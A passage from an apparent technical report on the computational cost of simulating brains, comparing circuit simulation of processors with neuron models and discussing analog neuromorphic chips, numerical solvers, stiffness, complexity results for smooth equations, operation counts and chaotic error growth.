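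Speed matters at least as much as size. A chip with a one-gigahertz clock completes a cycle every nanosecond, and its transistors switch within a small fraction of that time, so the simulator needs steps of roughly a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Modellers of detailed neurons commonly use steps of 0.025 milliseconds, 25 million times longer. The last row of the table assumes that each step takes as long to compute as one of Bao and Chitnis's iterations on the adder, about 0.57 milliseconds.

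| | Gigahertz chip | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1 picosecond | 0.025 milliseconds |
| Steps per simulated second | 1,000,000,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Cycles a 1 GHz processor completes during one step | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Computing time at 0.57 ms per step | 18 years | 23 seconds |

Real simulators lengthen their steps when little is changing, which would shorten the 18 years. But a step often needs more than one Newton iteration, and the adder is tiny compared with a whole processor.

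The third row explains most of the difference. Neurons are tractable to simulate largely because they are slow, and much less because their equations are simple. A processor has time for thousands of operations before a neuron's voltage changes much, but only a thousandth of a clock cycle for each step when it simulates a chip as fast as itself.

This advantage holds at the scale of a brain. Simulating one second of a processor with 10 billion transistors would take 10^22 transistor updates. Simulating one second of a brain, with each of its 10^15 synapses updated 40,000 times, would take 4 × 10^19 updates, or 250 times fewer. The two kinds of update require different amounts of arithmetic, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a brain's electrical activity could be easier to simulate than a modern processor's at the level of transistors. Engineers do not normally simulate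 whole processors at that level, so the comparison does not show that simulating a brain is practical.

### Simulating a processor as logic

To test a whole processor, engineers usually simulate its logic. A register-transfer simulation represents the contents of each register (a small store of bits) as zeros and ones and calculates the new contents once per clock cycle, ignoring the voltages in between. One update therefore replaces a thousand picosecond steps, and it uses simple logical operations instead of Newton iterations.

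The adder shows how much time this can save. Its simulation took about 29 seconds on 64 cores, while just one of those cores can add two 64-bit numbers with a single instruction in less than a nanosecond. The instruction produces the same sum more than ten billion times faster, but it doesn't give the voltages inside the circuit.

Simplifications that keep the circuit equations save far less computing time. Tang and Zhao replaced long chains of resistors and capacitors, which resemble stretches of dendrite without active channels, with simpler equivalents. Their simulations ran 8.8 per cent faster on average, with an error of 0.7 per cent.

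The logical description works because designers build the circuit to fit it. Each logic gate pushes a slightly weak signal back towards a full zero or one, so small errors do not accumulate. The clock also gives voltages time to settle before the next stage uses them. The description can still fail. Tang and Zhao point out that a design may pass a register-transfer simulation and still malfunction on a real chip because of physical effects, so engineers also simulate parts of it at the transistor level.

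Electronics therefore supports the second premise less than it first seems to. Engineers can simulate whole processors because a simpler description lets them avoid the computation needed to solve the circuit equations. Brain simulation would benefit in the same way only if neurons also had a description much simpler than their physics.

### Whether neurons allow the same shortcut

Some writers on brain simulation expect neurons to resemble transistors, in that much of their detailed behavior doesn't matter to the computation they perform. An accurate model of a transistor has many parameters, but a digital chip depends only on whether the transistor is on or off. More generally, physical objects are almost always more complicated than the jobs they do. Predicting exactly where a falling leaf will land takes a great deal of computation, but that doesn't make the leaf a powerful computer.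 Similarly, fully reproducing a neuron's response may take far more computation than the neuron contributes to thought.

Supporters of this view usually have the human cortex in mind, where billions of cells take part in general processes such as learning. They are less confident about a microscopic worm with about 300 neurons, because an animal with so few cells may have evolved to use each one's quirks.

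Critics answer that the comparison with transistors is circular. Engineers can ignore the molecular details of a chip because they could not have designed a working chip that depended on them. Neurons evolved without a designer who had to understand them, so they can depend on any physical effect that helps an animal survive. A neuron's variables may therefore not divide neatly into those that matter and those that do not. Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption of scale separation is that, at some level, they do.

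Evolution favours some robustness. Neurons keep working while their channels open and close at random and their proteins wear out and are replaced, so their function cannot depend on the exact state of every molecule. But a robust mechanism can still be complicated. For example, the calcium spike in Hay and colleagues' cortical cell is large and reliable, but a model with a single voltage for the whole cell leaves it out.

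Neurons also resemble logic gates only in part. A spike, like a gate's output, has a nearly fixed height, so small errors in its voltage do not build up along the axon. But its timing can vary continuously, and neurons have no clock that delays spikes until the voltages in the dendrites settle. A model that treats neurons as on or off would still need to include at least the timing of each spike.

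An argument that the cortex runs simple algorithms is also more useful for matching the brain's abilities than for simulating a particular brain, whose behaviour may depend on details that another design could omit. The section "How much of the neuron has to be modelled" covers the direct evidence on how simple neurons are.

Even if a simpler description exists, researchers still have to find it. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) tested how well neuroscience's methods could find one for a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and of Atari's video game system (Benster, *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*). Jonas and Kording simulated it running games such as Donkey Kong and analysed its activity as if it were a brain.

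In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the processor's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games it ran. A researcher might conclude that such a transistor was specialised for Donkey Kong, when it actually performs some basic operation that the other games don't need. Overall, Jonas and Kording found that the methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the processor handles information.

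The result is evidence against assuming that more recordings will automatically reveal the right level of description. It does not show that neurons lack one, because the methods also missed a simple description that certainly exists for the processor. It also does not rule out simulating a brain without understanding it. Jonas and Kording's simulated chip ran its games from a map of transistors and connections, without an account of what each part was for. A brain simulation could in principle work the same way, but it would need enough computing power to simulate the lower-level details.

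### Building the circuit instead of solving its equations

Another approach is to build an electronic circuit that behaves like a neuron, so that the circuit's physical behaviour performs the calculation. *The Settlers*, a memoir of the early days of neuron modelling, recounts how George Bekey of the Berkeley Instrument Company showed that an analog computer could solve the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for a spike in a few seconds. An analog computer represents each variable by a continuously changing voltage, so the calculation isn't divided into time steps.

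In *A Bio-Physically Inspired Silicon Neuron* (2005), Farquhar and Hasler built a neuron from six transistors and four capacitors. Earlier designers had tried to reproduce the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in silicon, which took large circuits. Farquhar and Hasler regarded those equations as curves fitted to data, and instead used a physical similarity between transistors and ion channels. At very low voltages, current flows through a transistor mainly by diffusion, as ions do through a channel, and depends exponentially on the controlling voltage.

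The sodium part of the circuit has four transistors and two capacitors. One transistor is the channel, and the other components control it so that its current rises quickly after a change in voltage and then fades, like the sodium current in the squid axon. The potassium part has two transistors and one capacitor and responds more slowly, over about 5 milliseconds. A fourth capacitor represents the membrane. The circuit is about the size of an AND gate, a basic unit of digital logic, and produces realistic spikes in real time. Farquhar and Hasler fitted more than 100 of these circuits on a chip 1.5 millimetres square.

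The circuit was hard to control. When a steady input current was just below the threshold, background electrical noise made the circuit fire at random. The noise also kept Farquhar and Hasler from reliably measuring how the firing rate depended on the input current, so they obtained that curve from a SPICE simulation. Because of small manufacturing differences between transistors, each neuron would probably need its own settings.

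Neurogrid, a circuit board developed at Stanford University, applies the analog approach on a much larger scale. *Neurogrid simulates cortical cell-types, active dendrites, and top-down attention* (Benjamin, 2021) describes the board's 16 chips, each with 65,536 silicon neurons. Analog circuits handle the currents in the cell bodies and dendrites, while digital links carry spikes between neurons. In one demonstration, the board simulated a million neurons with 8 billion synaptic connections in real time.

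Stanford's *Neurogrid* page says the board uses five watts where a supercomputer would need a megawatt, and describes this as a 100,000-fold energy saving. Benjamin's comparison with a Titan RTX graphics processor gives a smaller saving. The processor drew 250 watts and ran a model of 4 million neurons and 24 billion synapses 510 times slower than real time. By this calculation, it used about 210 nanojoules for each spike arriving at a synapse, about 1,800 times as much as Neurogrid's 0.12.

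The size of the saving depends on the digital machine chosen for comparison. It also depends on how often the neurons fire, because both machines use power between spikes. Benjamin's figure for the graphics processor assumes 25 spikes per second per neuron. At a lower rate, the same power would be divided among fewer spike arrivals, so the calculated energy per arrival would be higher.

Neurogrid is efficient because it fixes much of the model in hardware. A digital computer can run a more complicated model by taking longer, but an analog chip can represent only as many kinds of ion channel as its designers built in. Each Neurogrid neuron has two compartments, with up to four types of voltage-gated channel in the dendrite, while Hay and colleagues' model of one cortical cell has about 200 compartments and ten active currents.

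The board's synapses also cannot each have their own weight. According to Stanford, the board can store about 60 million connections. Each can reach about a hundred neighbouring neurons through shared local wiring, for a total of 6 billion synapses. This resembles the way real axons branch within a small area of cortex, but a copy of a particular brain would probably need a separate weight for every synapse.

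The silicon neurons also differ from one another. Calibration gives the population the right median values, but individual parameters typically vary by about 10 per cent. Benjamin argues that such variation can make a model more realistic, since real neurons differ much more. In a simulation of visual attention, differences between cells turned abrupt NMDA thresholds into a gradual response across the population. This variation may be an advantage for studying general mechanisms, but when the goal is to reproduce a specific cell, it is an error that a digital program would not have.

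A later chip, *Braindrop*, has 4,096 neurons in 0.65 square millimetres. The user specifies the equations that the network as a whole should follow, and software configures the neurons to follow them, automatically compensating for mismatched transistors and changes in temperature. This makes analog hardware easier to program, but the approach is better suited to making a network perform a given computation than to copying a given set of neurons. Braindrop uses 381 femtojoules per "equivalent synaptic operation", about 300 times less than Neurogrid's figure per spike arrival, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

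Analog hardware has not yet removed the need for digital simulation. In *Towards Scalable Digital Modeling of Networks of Biorealistic Silicon Neurons*, Bhattacharyya, Ayyappan and Hasler note that reconfigurable analog chips for large networks are not yet commercially available, and that it is uncertain how well such networks scale. They therefore wrote equations for the six-transistor neuron and solved them on digital hardware. To save computation, they replaced the exponentials in the equations with powers of two, which a processor can approximate with bit shifts and a little extra arithmetic.

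## What smoothness does for the cost of solving the equations

The second premise is that neuron equations take little computation to solve because they are smooth. Smoothness lets a solver reach high accuracy in few steps, but in most neuron models the fastest process in the equations limits the step size before accuracy does. The amount of computation then depends on how the solver handles that process and how many compartments it updates.

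### Accuracy and the order of a method

If the voltage V changes smoothly, a Taylor series gives its value a step of length h later:

V(t + h) = V + hV′ + (h²/2)V″ + (h³/6)V‴ + …

Euler's method keeps only the first two terms of the Taylor series, so each step has an error roughly proportional to h². The number of steps is proportional to 1/h, so the total error is proportional to h. Runge-Kutta methods evaluate the equation several times within a step and combine the results to match more of the series. A method of order p matches the series up to the term in h^p, and its total error is proportional to h^p. Halving the step therefore divides the error by 2^p.

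The leaking capacitor from the first section has an exact solution, so its errors are easy to calculate. After 10 milliseconds they are:

| Method | Order | Evaluations per step | Error, 1 ms steps | Error, 0.5 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 | 1 | 0.58 mV | 0.28 mV |
| Midpoint | 2 | 2 | 0.020 mV | 0.0048 mV |
| Classical Runge-Kutta | 4 | 4 | 0.00001 mV | 0.0000006 mV |

The errors shrink by factors of about 2, 4 and 16. Euler's method would need more than 500,000 steps to match the accuracy the fourth-order method reaches in ten.

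This advantage depends on how large the derivatives are as well as whether they exist, because the neglected terms contain them. The second derivative of the capacitor's voltage never exceeds 0.3 millivolts per millisecond squared. During a Hodgkin-Huxley spike, the voltage's second derivative exceeds 1,000, so an Euler step of the same length has a far larger error. If the right-hand side jumps at an unknown moment within a step, all three methods are generally only first-order accurate.

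### Stiffness

Euler's method can fail with long steps even when the capacitor has almost reached its final voltage and very little is changing. With 50-millisecond steps, it sent the voltage to +80 and then −520 millivolts. Each step multiplies the distance from the final voltage by 1 − h/τ, where h is the step length and τ is the time constant. If h is more than 2τ, this factor is below −1, and any small deviation grows at every step.

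The fastest process in a set of equations sets the limit, even after that process has settled and no longer affects the result. This is why simple solvers need so much computation for stiff equations. Higher-order methods barely raise the limit. It is still 2τ for the midpoint method and about 2.8τ for the classical Runge-Kutta method.

At the peak of a Hodgkin-Huxley spike, the membrane's time constant falls to between 0.019 and 0.032 milliseconds. Euler's method therefore becomes unstable there with steps longer than about 0.04 to 0.06 milliseconds.

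Dividing the cell into compartments lowers the limit on step size. In the dendrite described earlier, a compartment 20 micrometres long evens out its voltage with its neighbours in about 0.008 milliseconds. The fastest pattern in a long chain, with alternate compartments high and low, decays twice as fast, so the longest stable step is also about 0.008 milliseconds. Halving the compartment length reduces that step to 0.002 milliseconds, which requires 500,000 steps per simulated second, even if the cell is at rest.

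Adding biological detail can make the problem much worse. *Simulations of Complex and Microscopic Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology* covers a heart-cell model that represents its channels as Markov chains, in which a channel moves at random among several states. The equations for the average occupancy of those states are smooth, but the paper reports that they still needed steps of 0.0001 milliseconds for stability, or 10 million steps per simulated second.

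### Solvers for stiff neurons

One way around the limit uses the form of the gating equations. If V stays fixed during a step, the equation for m is the same as that of a leaking capacitor, with an exact solution:

m(t + h) = m∞ + (m(t) − m∞) exp(−h/τ_m)

where m∞ is the steady value at that voltage and τ_m the time constant. This is the exponential Euler method, which the simulation software *ANNarchy* offers in an equivalent form. Suppose that V is +40 millivolts, m is 0.2 and the step is 0.5 milliseconds. Ordinary Euler gives m = 3.4, which is impossible for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The exponential formula gives 0.98.

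The formula cannot become unstable in this way, but it can be inaccurate, because the voltage does change during the step. Tian and Zhou (2020), in *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks*, measured the effect in a network of 100 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with random input. They compared a second-order Runge-Kutta method, a second-order exponential method and an adaptive method that switches between the two. These are the average firing rates over 10 simulated seconds, with the approximate computing time on one processor:

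| Time step | Runge-Kutta | Exponential | Adaptive | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms | 13.61 Hz | 13.60 Hz | 13.61 Hz | 15 s |
| 0.05 ms | no result | 13.52 Hz | 13.62 Hz | 6 s |
| 0.1 ms | no result | 13.25 Hz | 13.62 Hz | 3 s |
| 0.2 ms | no result | 12.25 Hz | 13.63 Hz | 1.5 s |
| 1 ms | no result | 1.76 Hz | no result | 0.3 s |

The Runge-Kutta method stayed accurate as the time step grew, until it failed at a step between 0.02 and 0.05 milliseconds, roughly the calculated stability limit. The exponential method still ran with a step of 1 millisecond but missed 87 per cent of the spikes.

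Tian and Zhou traced much of the exponential method's error to the quiet periods between spikes. The method splits the equation into a part it solves exactly and a remainder it approximates. Between spikes the two parts are large and almost cancel, so even a small relative error in the remainder can be large compared with their sum. The adaptive method therefore uses the exponential formula only for 3.5 milliseconds after the voltage passes −50 millivolts, and Runge-Kutta otherwise. With steps of 0.277 milliseconds, it finished in 1.15 seconds and gave a firing rate within 0.6 per cent of the correct one.

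For a cell with many compartments, most simulators use the implicit steps introduced in the section on electronic circuits. An implicit Euler step divides a deviation by 1 + h/τ, so the deviation shrinks however long the step is. But the new voltages of all the compartments depend on one another, so the program has to solve for them together. If it holds the channel conductances fixed during the step, the equations are linear and need no Newton iterations.

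Solving n linear equations by general elimination takes about 2n³/3 operations, or 5.3 million for a cell with 200 compartments. Hines (1984), in *Efficient computation of branched nerve equations*, used the cell's branching shape to avoid most of this work. In a tree, every compartment except the root has exactly one neighbour on the side towards the root, its parent. The method has two passes:

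1. Start at the tips. A tip's equation contains only its own voltage and its parent's, so the program can use it to remove the tip's voltage from the parent's equation. Once it has done this for all of a parent's branches, the parent's equation has the same simple form. The program continues until only the root's voltage is left.
2. Calculate the root's voltage and work back outwards, substituting each known voltage into the equations of the next compartments.

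The two passes take about eight operations per compartment, or 1,600 for the whole cell, more than 3,000 times fewer than general elimination. They suffice only when the connected compartments form a tree, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, can close a loop.

Simulators often combine these methods. *EDEN*, a general-purpose neural simulator, uses exponential Euler for Hodgkin-Huxley gates, ordinary Euler for synapses and most other mechanisms, and a method equivalent to Hines's for the flow of charge within each cell.

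A program can also vary its steps, taking short ones during spikes and long ones between them. Measurements in *NeuroML-DB*, a database of neuron models, show that the number of steps per simulated second is then roughly a baseline plus a fixed number for each spike, so this method suits cells that seldom fire. But in a network, each incoming spike changes the current abruptly, and the solver has to shorten its steps. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each active 0.1 to 1 times a second, receives 100 to 10,000 spikes per second. At the upper end, a spike arrives every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so long steps are rarely possible.

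### What complexity theory guarantees

These solvers work well on neurons, but the premise relies on a general principle that smooth equations take little computation to solve. Complexity theorists have studied how far that is true. They usually count a problem as efficiently solvable if the computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size n of the task, such as n² or n³.

The theorem of Vergis and colleagues concerns equations of the form dy/dt = f(y, t) in which f satisfies a Lipschitz condition. This means that when y changes by some amount, f changes by at most λ times as much, for a fixed number λ. They showed that the error of Euler's method after a time T is at most

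hR(e^{λT} − 1)/(2λ)

where R is the largest second derivative of the solution, before allowing for rounding. For a fixed T and λ, the number of steps needed is therefore proportional to R and to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

The exponential factor makes this guarantee very weak over long periods. For the leaking capacitor, λ is 0.1 per millisecond, so over one second the factor is e^100, or about 10^43. The actual error after one second is practically zero, because the calculated and true voltages have both settled at −40 millivolts. The bound is large because it must also hold for equations whose errors grow at the rate λ, whereas the capacitor's errors shrink at that rate. For a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, whose λ is hundreds of times larger, the theorem gives no useful estimate of how much computation a one-second simulation needs. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes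 most early work in the field, including that of Vergis and colleagues, as only marginally relevant to current theory.

Later work uses a stricter definition of efficiency, under which a method must reach an error of 2^−n in time polynomial in n, the number of correct binary digits. Euler's method is inefficient by this definition because each extra digit doubles the number of steps.

Akitoshi Kawamura showed in *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* (2010) that even if f is easy to compute and satisfies a Lipschitz condition, the equation's solution can be as hard to compute as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems make up the class PSPACE, and computer scientists widely believe that some of them take more than polynomial time to solve.

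Kawamura, Ota and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Complexity of Smooth Differential Equations*, then investigated whether more smoothness helps. They assumed throughout that f is itself computable in polynomial time:

| Condition on f | How hard the solution can be |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz | As hard as anything in PSPACE |
| Continuously differentiable once | As hard as anything in PSPACE |
| Continuously differentiable k times, for any fixed k from 2 up | Hard for the counting hierarchy, a class within PSPACE |
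| Infinitely differentiable | No hardness result |
| Analytic | Polynomial time |

Their proof encodes a computation in the equation. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into infinitely many pieces, one for each instance of a hard yes-or-no problem. Within each piece, f has ripples that push the solution through the steps of a calculation. The ripples have to be extremely small to keep f smooth. At the midpoint of each piece, the solution is zero if the answer is no and slightly above zero if it is yes. A solver that could quickly find enough digits of the solution would also solve the hard problem quickly.

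Nobody has reason to think that neurons contain such ripples, and a simulation accurate to 0.1 millivolts would miss nearly all of them anyway. But the result shows that having many derivatives does not by itself make an equation easy to solve, so the argument about neurons has to rest on some stronger property of their equations.

That property is analyticity, which means that near every point the function equals the sum of its own Taylor series. This is a stronger condition than having infinitely many derivatives. It lets a solver calculate the Taylor coefficients of the solution from those of f. Within the range where the series converges well, each further term reduces the error by a roughly constant factor, so the number of terms needed for n digits of accuracy is proportional to n.

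The Hodgkin-Huxley functions belong to this easier class, because products, powers and exponentials are analytic, and so are the quotients in the rate formulas at every real voltage, given the limits assigned earlier. The polynomial-time result of Kawamura and colleagues requires that the solution not grow too fast and that the solver have the Taylor coefficients of f as well as its values. The model meets both conditions. Its gates stay between 0 and 1, its batteries keep the voltage in a narrow range, and explicit formulas give the coefficients. A program would still have to restart the series often, because a spike covers more than 100 millivolts, while the series for the closing rate of h, centred on −35 millivolts, converges only within about 31 millivolts of that centre. Each abrupt synaptic input would force another restart.

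Smooth equations can also perform any computation that a digital computer can. Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016) proved in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* that the problems digital computers solve in polynomial time are exactly those that equations with polynomial right-hand sides solve along curves of polynomial length. They used length rather than time because an equation can always be rescaled to finish sooner, but its solution still travels the same distance. The work in a smooth system therefore depends on how far its variables move. In a neuron that distance is modest, since the voltage travels a little over 200 millivolts in each spike and the total grows in proportion to the simulated time.

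Even knowing that a method runs in polynomial time is little help in estimating how much computation it takes in practice. General elimination and Hines's method both run in polynomial time, but on a cell with 200 compartments, general elimination takes thousands of times as many operations. Estimating the computation needed to simulate a neuron therefore requires counting the operations the chosen method performs.

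### Operations for a point neuron

The most widely used counts come from Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*. He assumed Euler's method with a fixed step, chosen for reasonable accuracy, and counted each exponential as ten operations:

| Model | Time step | FLOPs per step | FLOPs per simulated ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 4, plus a comparison | about 5 |
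| Izhikevich | 1 ms | 13 | 13 |
| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 0.25 ms | 18 | 72 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 ms | 120 | 1,200 |

The FitzHugh-Nagumo model is a two-variable simplification of Hodgkin-Huxley. Each step takes only slightly more computation than a step of the Izhikevich model, but FitzHugh-Nagumo needs four times as many steps because it traces the whole spike instead of resetting. Izhikevich concluded that his model could reproduce all 20 firing behaviours he considered with about a hundredth of the computation needed for Hodgkin-Huxley, which he called "extremely expensive".

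This comparison depends heavily on the step sizes, which are open to dispute. With the squid axon's parameters, a step of 0.1 milliseconds exceeds Euler's stability limit at the peak of the spike, and Tian and Zhou got no result from a Runge-Kutta method with a step of 0.05 milliseconds. At a step of 0.02 milliseconds, the same 120 operations per step come to 6,000 per millisecond.

The 1-millisecond step also makes the Izhikevich model look better than it is. If v has reached −20 millivolts, with the recovery variable u at its resting value of −14 and no input current, the exact solution reaches the cut-off of +30 millivolts in 0.32 milliseconds. Euler's method calculates a rate of 70 millivolts per millisecond, steps to +50 and records the spike at the end of the full millisecond, about 0.7 milliseconds late.

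To compare the models fairly, Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, solved the Hodgkin-Huxley, Izhikevich and leaky integrate-and-fire models with Euler, fourth-order Runge-Kutta and exponential Euler methods. They found the time step each needed to be accurate, then counted operations. The integrate-and-fire model needed the fewest, while the other two were about equal. They tested only regular spiking, so the result may not hold for every firing pattern, but it undermines the common assumption that a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron must take a hundred times as much computation as a simplified one that fires realistically.

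Estimates of the computation per step also depend on which operations are counted and in what units. *Evolving spiking neural networks* puts an Euler step at about 7 FLOPs for leaky integrate-and-fire and 16 for the Izhikevich model, not counting the threshold check and reset. *Phase diagrams and dynamics of a computationally efficient map-based neuron model* argues for using processor cycles per step instead of FLOPs per millisecond, partly because models take very different numbers of steps to settle after a spike. Differences of this size affect the total computation far less than the step size or the number of compartments does.

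Real programs run at speeds broadly consistent with the counts. Simulating 10 seconds of Tian and Zhou's 100-neuron network took 15 seconds with the Runge-Kutta method, so the processor could have simulated about 67 neurons in real time. With the adaptive method, it could have simulated about 870.

### Jumps in the integrate-and-fire model

The model that needs the least computation in these counts is the one that is not smooth. Its lack of smoothness adds no computation between spikes, because the program can use the exact solution there, but it makes the reset difficult to time.

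If the leaking capacitor's threshold is lowered slightly to −51 millivolts, it should fire every 10.03 milliseconds, or 99.7 times a second. A program with 1-millisecond steps calculates −51.04 millivolts at 10 milliseconds, just short of the threshold, and records the spike at 11 milliseconds. The simulated cell therefore fires only 90.9 times a second, an error of 9 per cent, even though every voltage the program calculated was exact. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds reduce the error to 0.7 per cent.

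In a network, using fixed steps also gives all spikes within a step the same time, so cells that should fire slightly apart appear to fire together. Hansel and colleagues showed that standard Euler and second-order Runge-Kutta methods need very small steps to reproduce synchronization correctly in large integrate-and-fire networks. With such small steps, a model that needs 5 FLOPs per step can lose much of its computational advantage over a smooth model that can use longer steps.

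A simple remedy is to draw a straight line between the voltages before and after the threshold crossing, estimate when the line crossed the threshold, and correct the reset accordingly. Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998) proposed this improvement to the standard algorithms in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, and Shelley and Tao (2001) note in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks* that Shelley developed the same approach independently. In the example, the line through −51.04 and −49.99 millivolts gives a spike time of 10.035 milliseconds, within 0.002 milliseconds of the exact value.

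Smooth neuron models need similar care when they exchange spikes. Tian and Zhou found that their Runge-Kutta method was only first-order accurate if it assigned each spike to the end of the time step in which it occurred. Interpolating the spike times and correcting the synaptic conductances restored second-order accuracy. The section "How accurate the solution has to be" covers how far the remaining timing errors spread through a network, where chaos can amplify them.

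### Operations for a detailed cell

The cost of a detailed model is the number of compartments, times the operations per compartment, times the number of steps. Hay and colleagues' cortical cell has about 200 compartments and ten active currents. Assume that these currents need 16 gating variables between them. Izhikevich's count for Hodgkin-Huxley comes to 40 operations for each of its three gates, and the exponential Euler method adds about ten for one more exponential. A rough count for one compartment in one step is then:

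| Task | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Updating 16 gates, at 50 each | 800 |
| Adding up the currents | 55 |
| Calcium and synaptic conductances | 50 |
| Hines's two passes | 8 |
| Total | about 900 |

A cell with 200 compartments therefore requires 180,000 FLOPs per step. At the usual step of 0.025 milliseconds, a simulated second takes 40,000 steps, so the cell needs about 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s to run in real time. That is roughly 6,000 times Izhikevich's figure for a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron and more than a million times his figure for an integrate-and-fire neuron.

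The estimate could easily be too high by a factor of three or more, because most compartments lack some of the channels and a program can look up the rates in a table instead of calculating exponentials. It could also be too low, since a model with finer compartments or more kinds of channel needs proportionally more computation.

Thousands of synapses add less computation than one might expect. If synapses of one type on the same compartment have conductances that rise and decay by the same linear rule, the program can sum the conductances and update only the total. Each synapse then requires a few operations when a spike arrives and none at other times. The shortcut fails for synapses whose conductances follow different or nonlinear rules.

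Most of the operations in the table are spent on the gates, because Hines's method lets the flow of charge between compartments be solved with almost no computation. The computation needed to simulate a detailed cell therefore depends mainly on how much biology the model includes. Smoothness helps keep the number of steps down to 40,000 a second, but only with solvers that remove the stability limit.

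### Measured speeds

Graphics processors (GPUs) perform thousands of operations at once, which suits the gate calculations because each compartment's channels can be updated independently. Hines's method suits GPUs less well because it can't process a compartment until it has processed all its branches, so much of the work within a single cell happens in sequence.

Splitting a cell across processors can shorten the simulation time. In *Fully implicit parallel simulation of single neurons* (Hines, Markram and Schürmann, 2008), speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, up to about a dozen per neuron, with no loss of accuracy. *A GPU-based computational framework that bridges neuron simulation and artificial intelligence* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds the best possible schedule for any given cell. Its software, DeepDendrite, repeatedly picks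 the compartments farthest from the root among those that are ready to be processed. For a cell with 15 compartments, four parallel threads reduced the number of sequential steps from 14 to five.

On six detailed models of real neurons, using 16 threads reduced the number of sequential steps to between 7 and 10 per cent of the original, while the number of arithmetic operations hardly changed. More threads gave no further improvement, because the remaining compartments depended on one another's results and had to be computed in order. The method ran 60 to 1,500 times faster than the standard simulator NEURON, with identical accuracy. Much of that gain comes from using a GPU instead of a single processor thread; the 16-thread version was about 15 times faster than an existing GPU method.

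The shape of the cell limits how much of the calculation can run in parallel. *A NEST-based framework unlocks massively parallel simulation of networks of multi-compartment neurons* compares two artificial extremes. The calculation runs efficiently in parallel when every compartment is a separate branch, but it cannot run in parallel when the compartments form one long chain.

Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) used *Jaxley* to simulate a network of 2,000 neurons with realistic shapes and Hodgkin-Huxley channels, joined by a million synapses, on one A100 GPU. The model had 3.92 million variables. Simulating 200 milliseconds of activity in 8,000 implicit steps took 21 seconds, which is 105 times longer than real time. If run time scales in proportion to the number of neurons, the same chip could simulate about 19 such neurons in real time.

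A FLOP count alone would have greatly overestimated the simulation's speed. At 40 operations per variable per step, the network needs about 6 × 10^12 FLOPs per simulated second. The A100 is rated at 19.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s in single precision, and at that rate it would have run the network three times faster than real time. The measured speed was more than 300 times lower, partly because the steps have to run one after another. Processors also spend time moving data, which the section "What large brain simulations have cost" covers.

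### Using smoothness to fit a model

Smoothness also makes a model's parameters easier to fit. If every operation in a simulation is differentiable, a program can calculate how the result would change with each parameter and adjust them all at once to improve the fit. Deistler and colleagues did this with backpropagation, the method engineers use to train artificial neural networks. For their network of 2,000 neurons, calculating the effect of 3.2 million parameters took 144 seconds. Changing the parameters one at a time and rerunning the simulation each time would have taken more than two years.

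Gradient descent helps most when a model has many free parameters. In a layer 5 cell model with 1,390 of them, it closely matched an artificial recording within 100 rounds, while an evolutionary algorithm still had an error about 100 times larger after 500. With 19 parameters, gradient descent needed about a tenth as many simulations as the evolutionary algorithm. On recordings from four real cells, however, the two methods fit about equally well. The measure of fit also has to be smooth. A spike count changes in whole numbers and so has no gradient to follow, so Deistler and colleagues used quantities such as the average voltage.

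Even a fast fit needs enough data to be reliable. In *Efficient optimization of ODE neuron models using gradient descent*, Jones and Kording (2024) could identify the channel densities throughout a model neuron's dendrites when they stimulated and recorded every compartment. With fewer recording sites, the estimates gradually became less reliable.

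## How accurate the solution has to be

With suitable time steps, a solver can follow a single neuron's voltage to within a small fraction of a millivolt. In a network, an error of that size can shift one spike, which shifts the spikes it triggers, until the calculated activity no longer matches the exact solution. The third premise is that such errors do no harm, because living neurons already tolerate larger disturbances.

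### How fast errors grow

Mathematicians call a system chaotic if small differences between two starting states grow exponentially:

difference after time t ≈ initial difference × e^{λt}

The growth rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Suppose λ is 0.1 per millisecond, so errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 10 milliseconds. Over one second they grow by e^100, or about 10^43, the same factor as in the earlier bound on Euler's method. Each additional second of prediction with the same final accuracy therefore requires about 43 more correct decimal digits, or 144 more bits, at the start.

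Double-precision numbers hold about 16 decimal digits. In this example, an error in the last digit would grow as large as the voltage in about 370 milliseconds. A program can calculate with more digits, and for analytic equations the computation then grows only polynomially with the simulated time. But it would also need the starting state to that many digits, and a real neuron's state is not defined that precisely. One ion crossing the membrane of the 100-picofarad cell used earlier changes its voltage by about 0.0000016 millivolts. At the assumed growth rate, that difference would reach 100 millivolts in about 180 milliseconds.

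A small change can alter the activity of a whole simulated network. *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) simulated a million neurons of the cortex and the thalamus, a deeper structure that relays signals to the cortex. Izhikevich and Edelman turned off all random input, ran the model twice from the same state, and added one spike to one neuron in the second run. On average, the total electrical activity of the two runs differed by one standard deviation after 400 milliseconds, and the change eventually reached every neuron. Removing a spike had the same effect, whichever type of neuron it came from. A single extra synaptic input often had no effect, and when it did, the effect took longer to spread.

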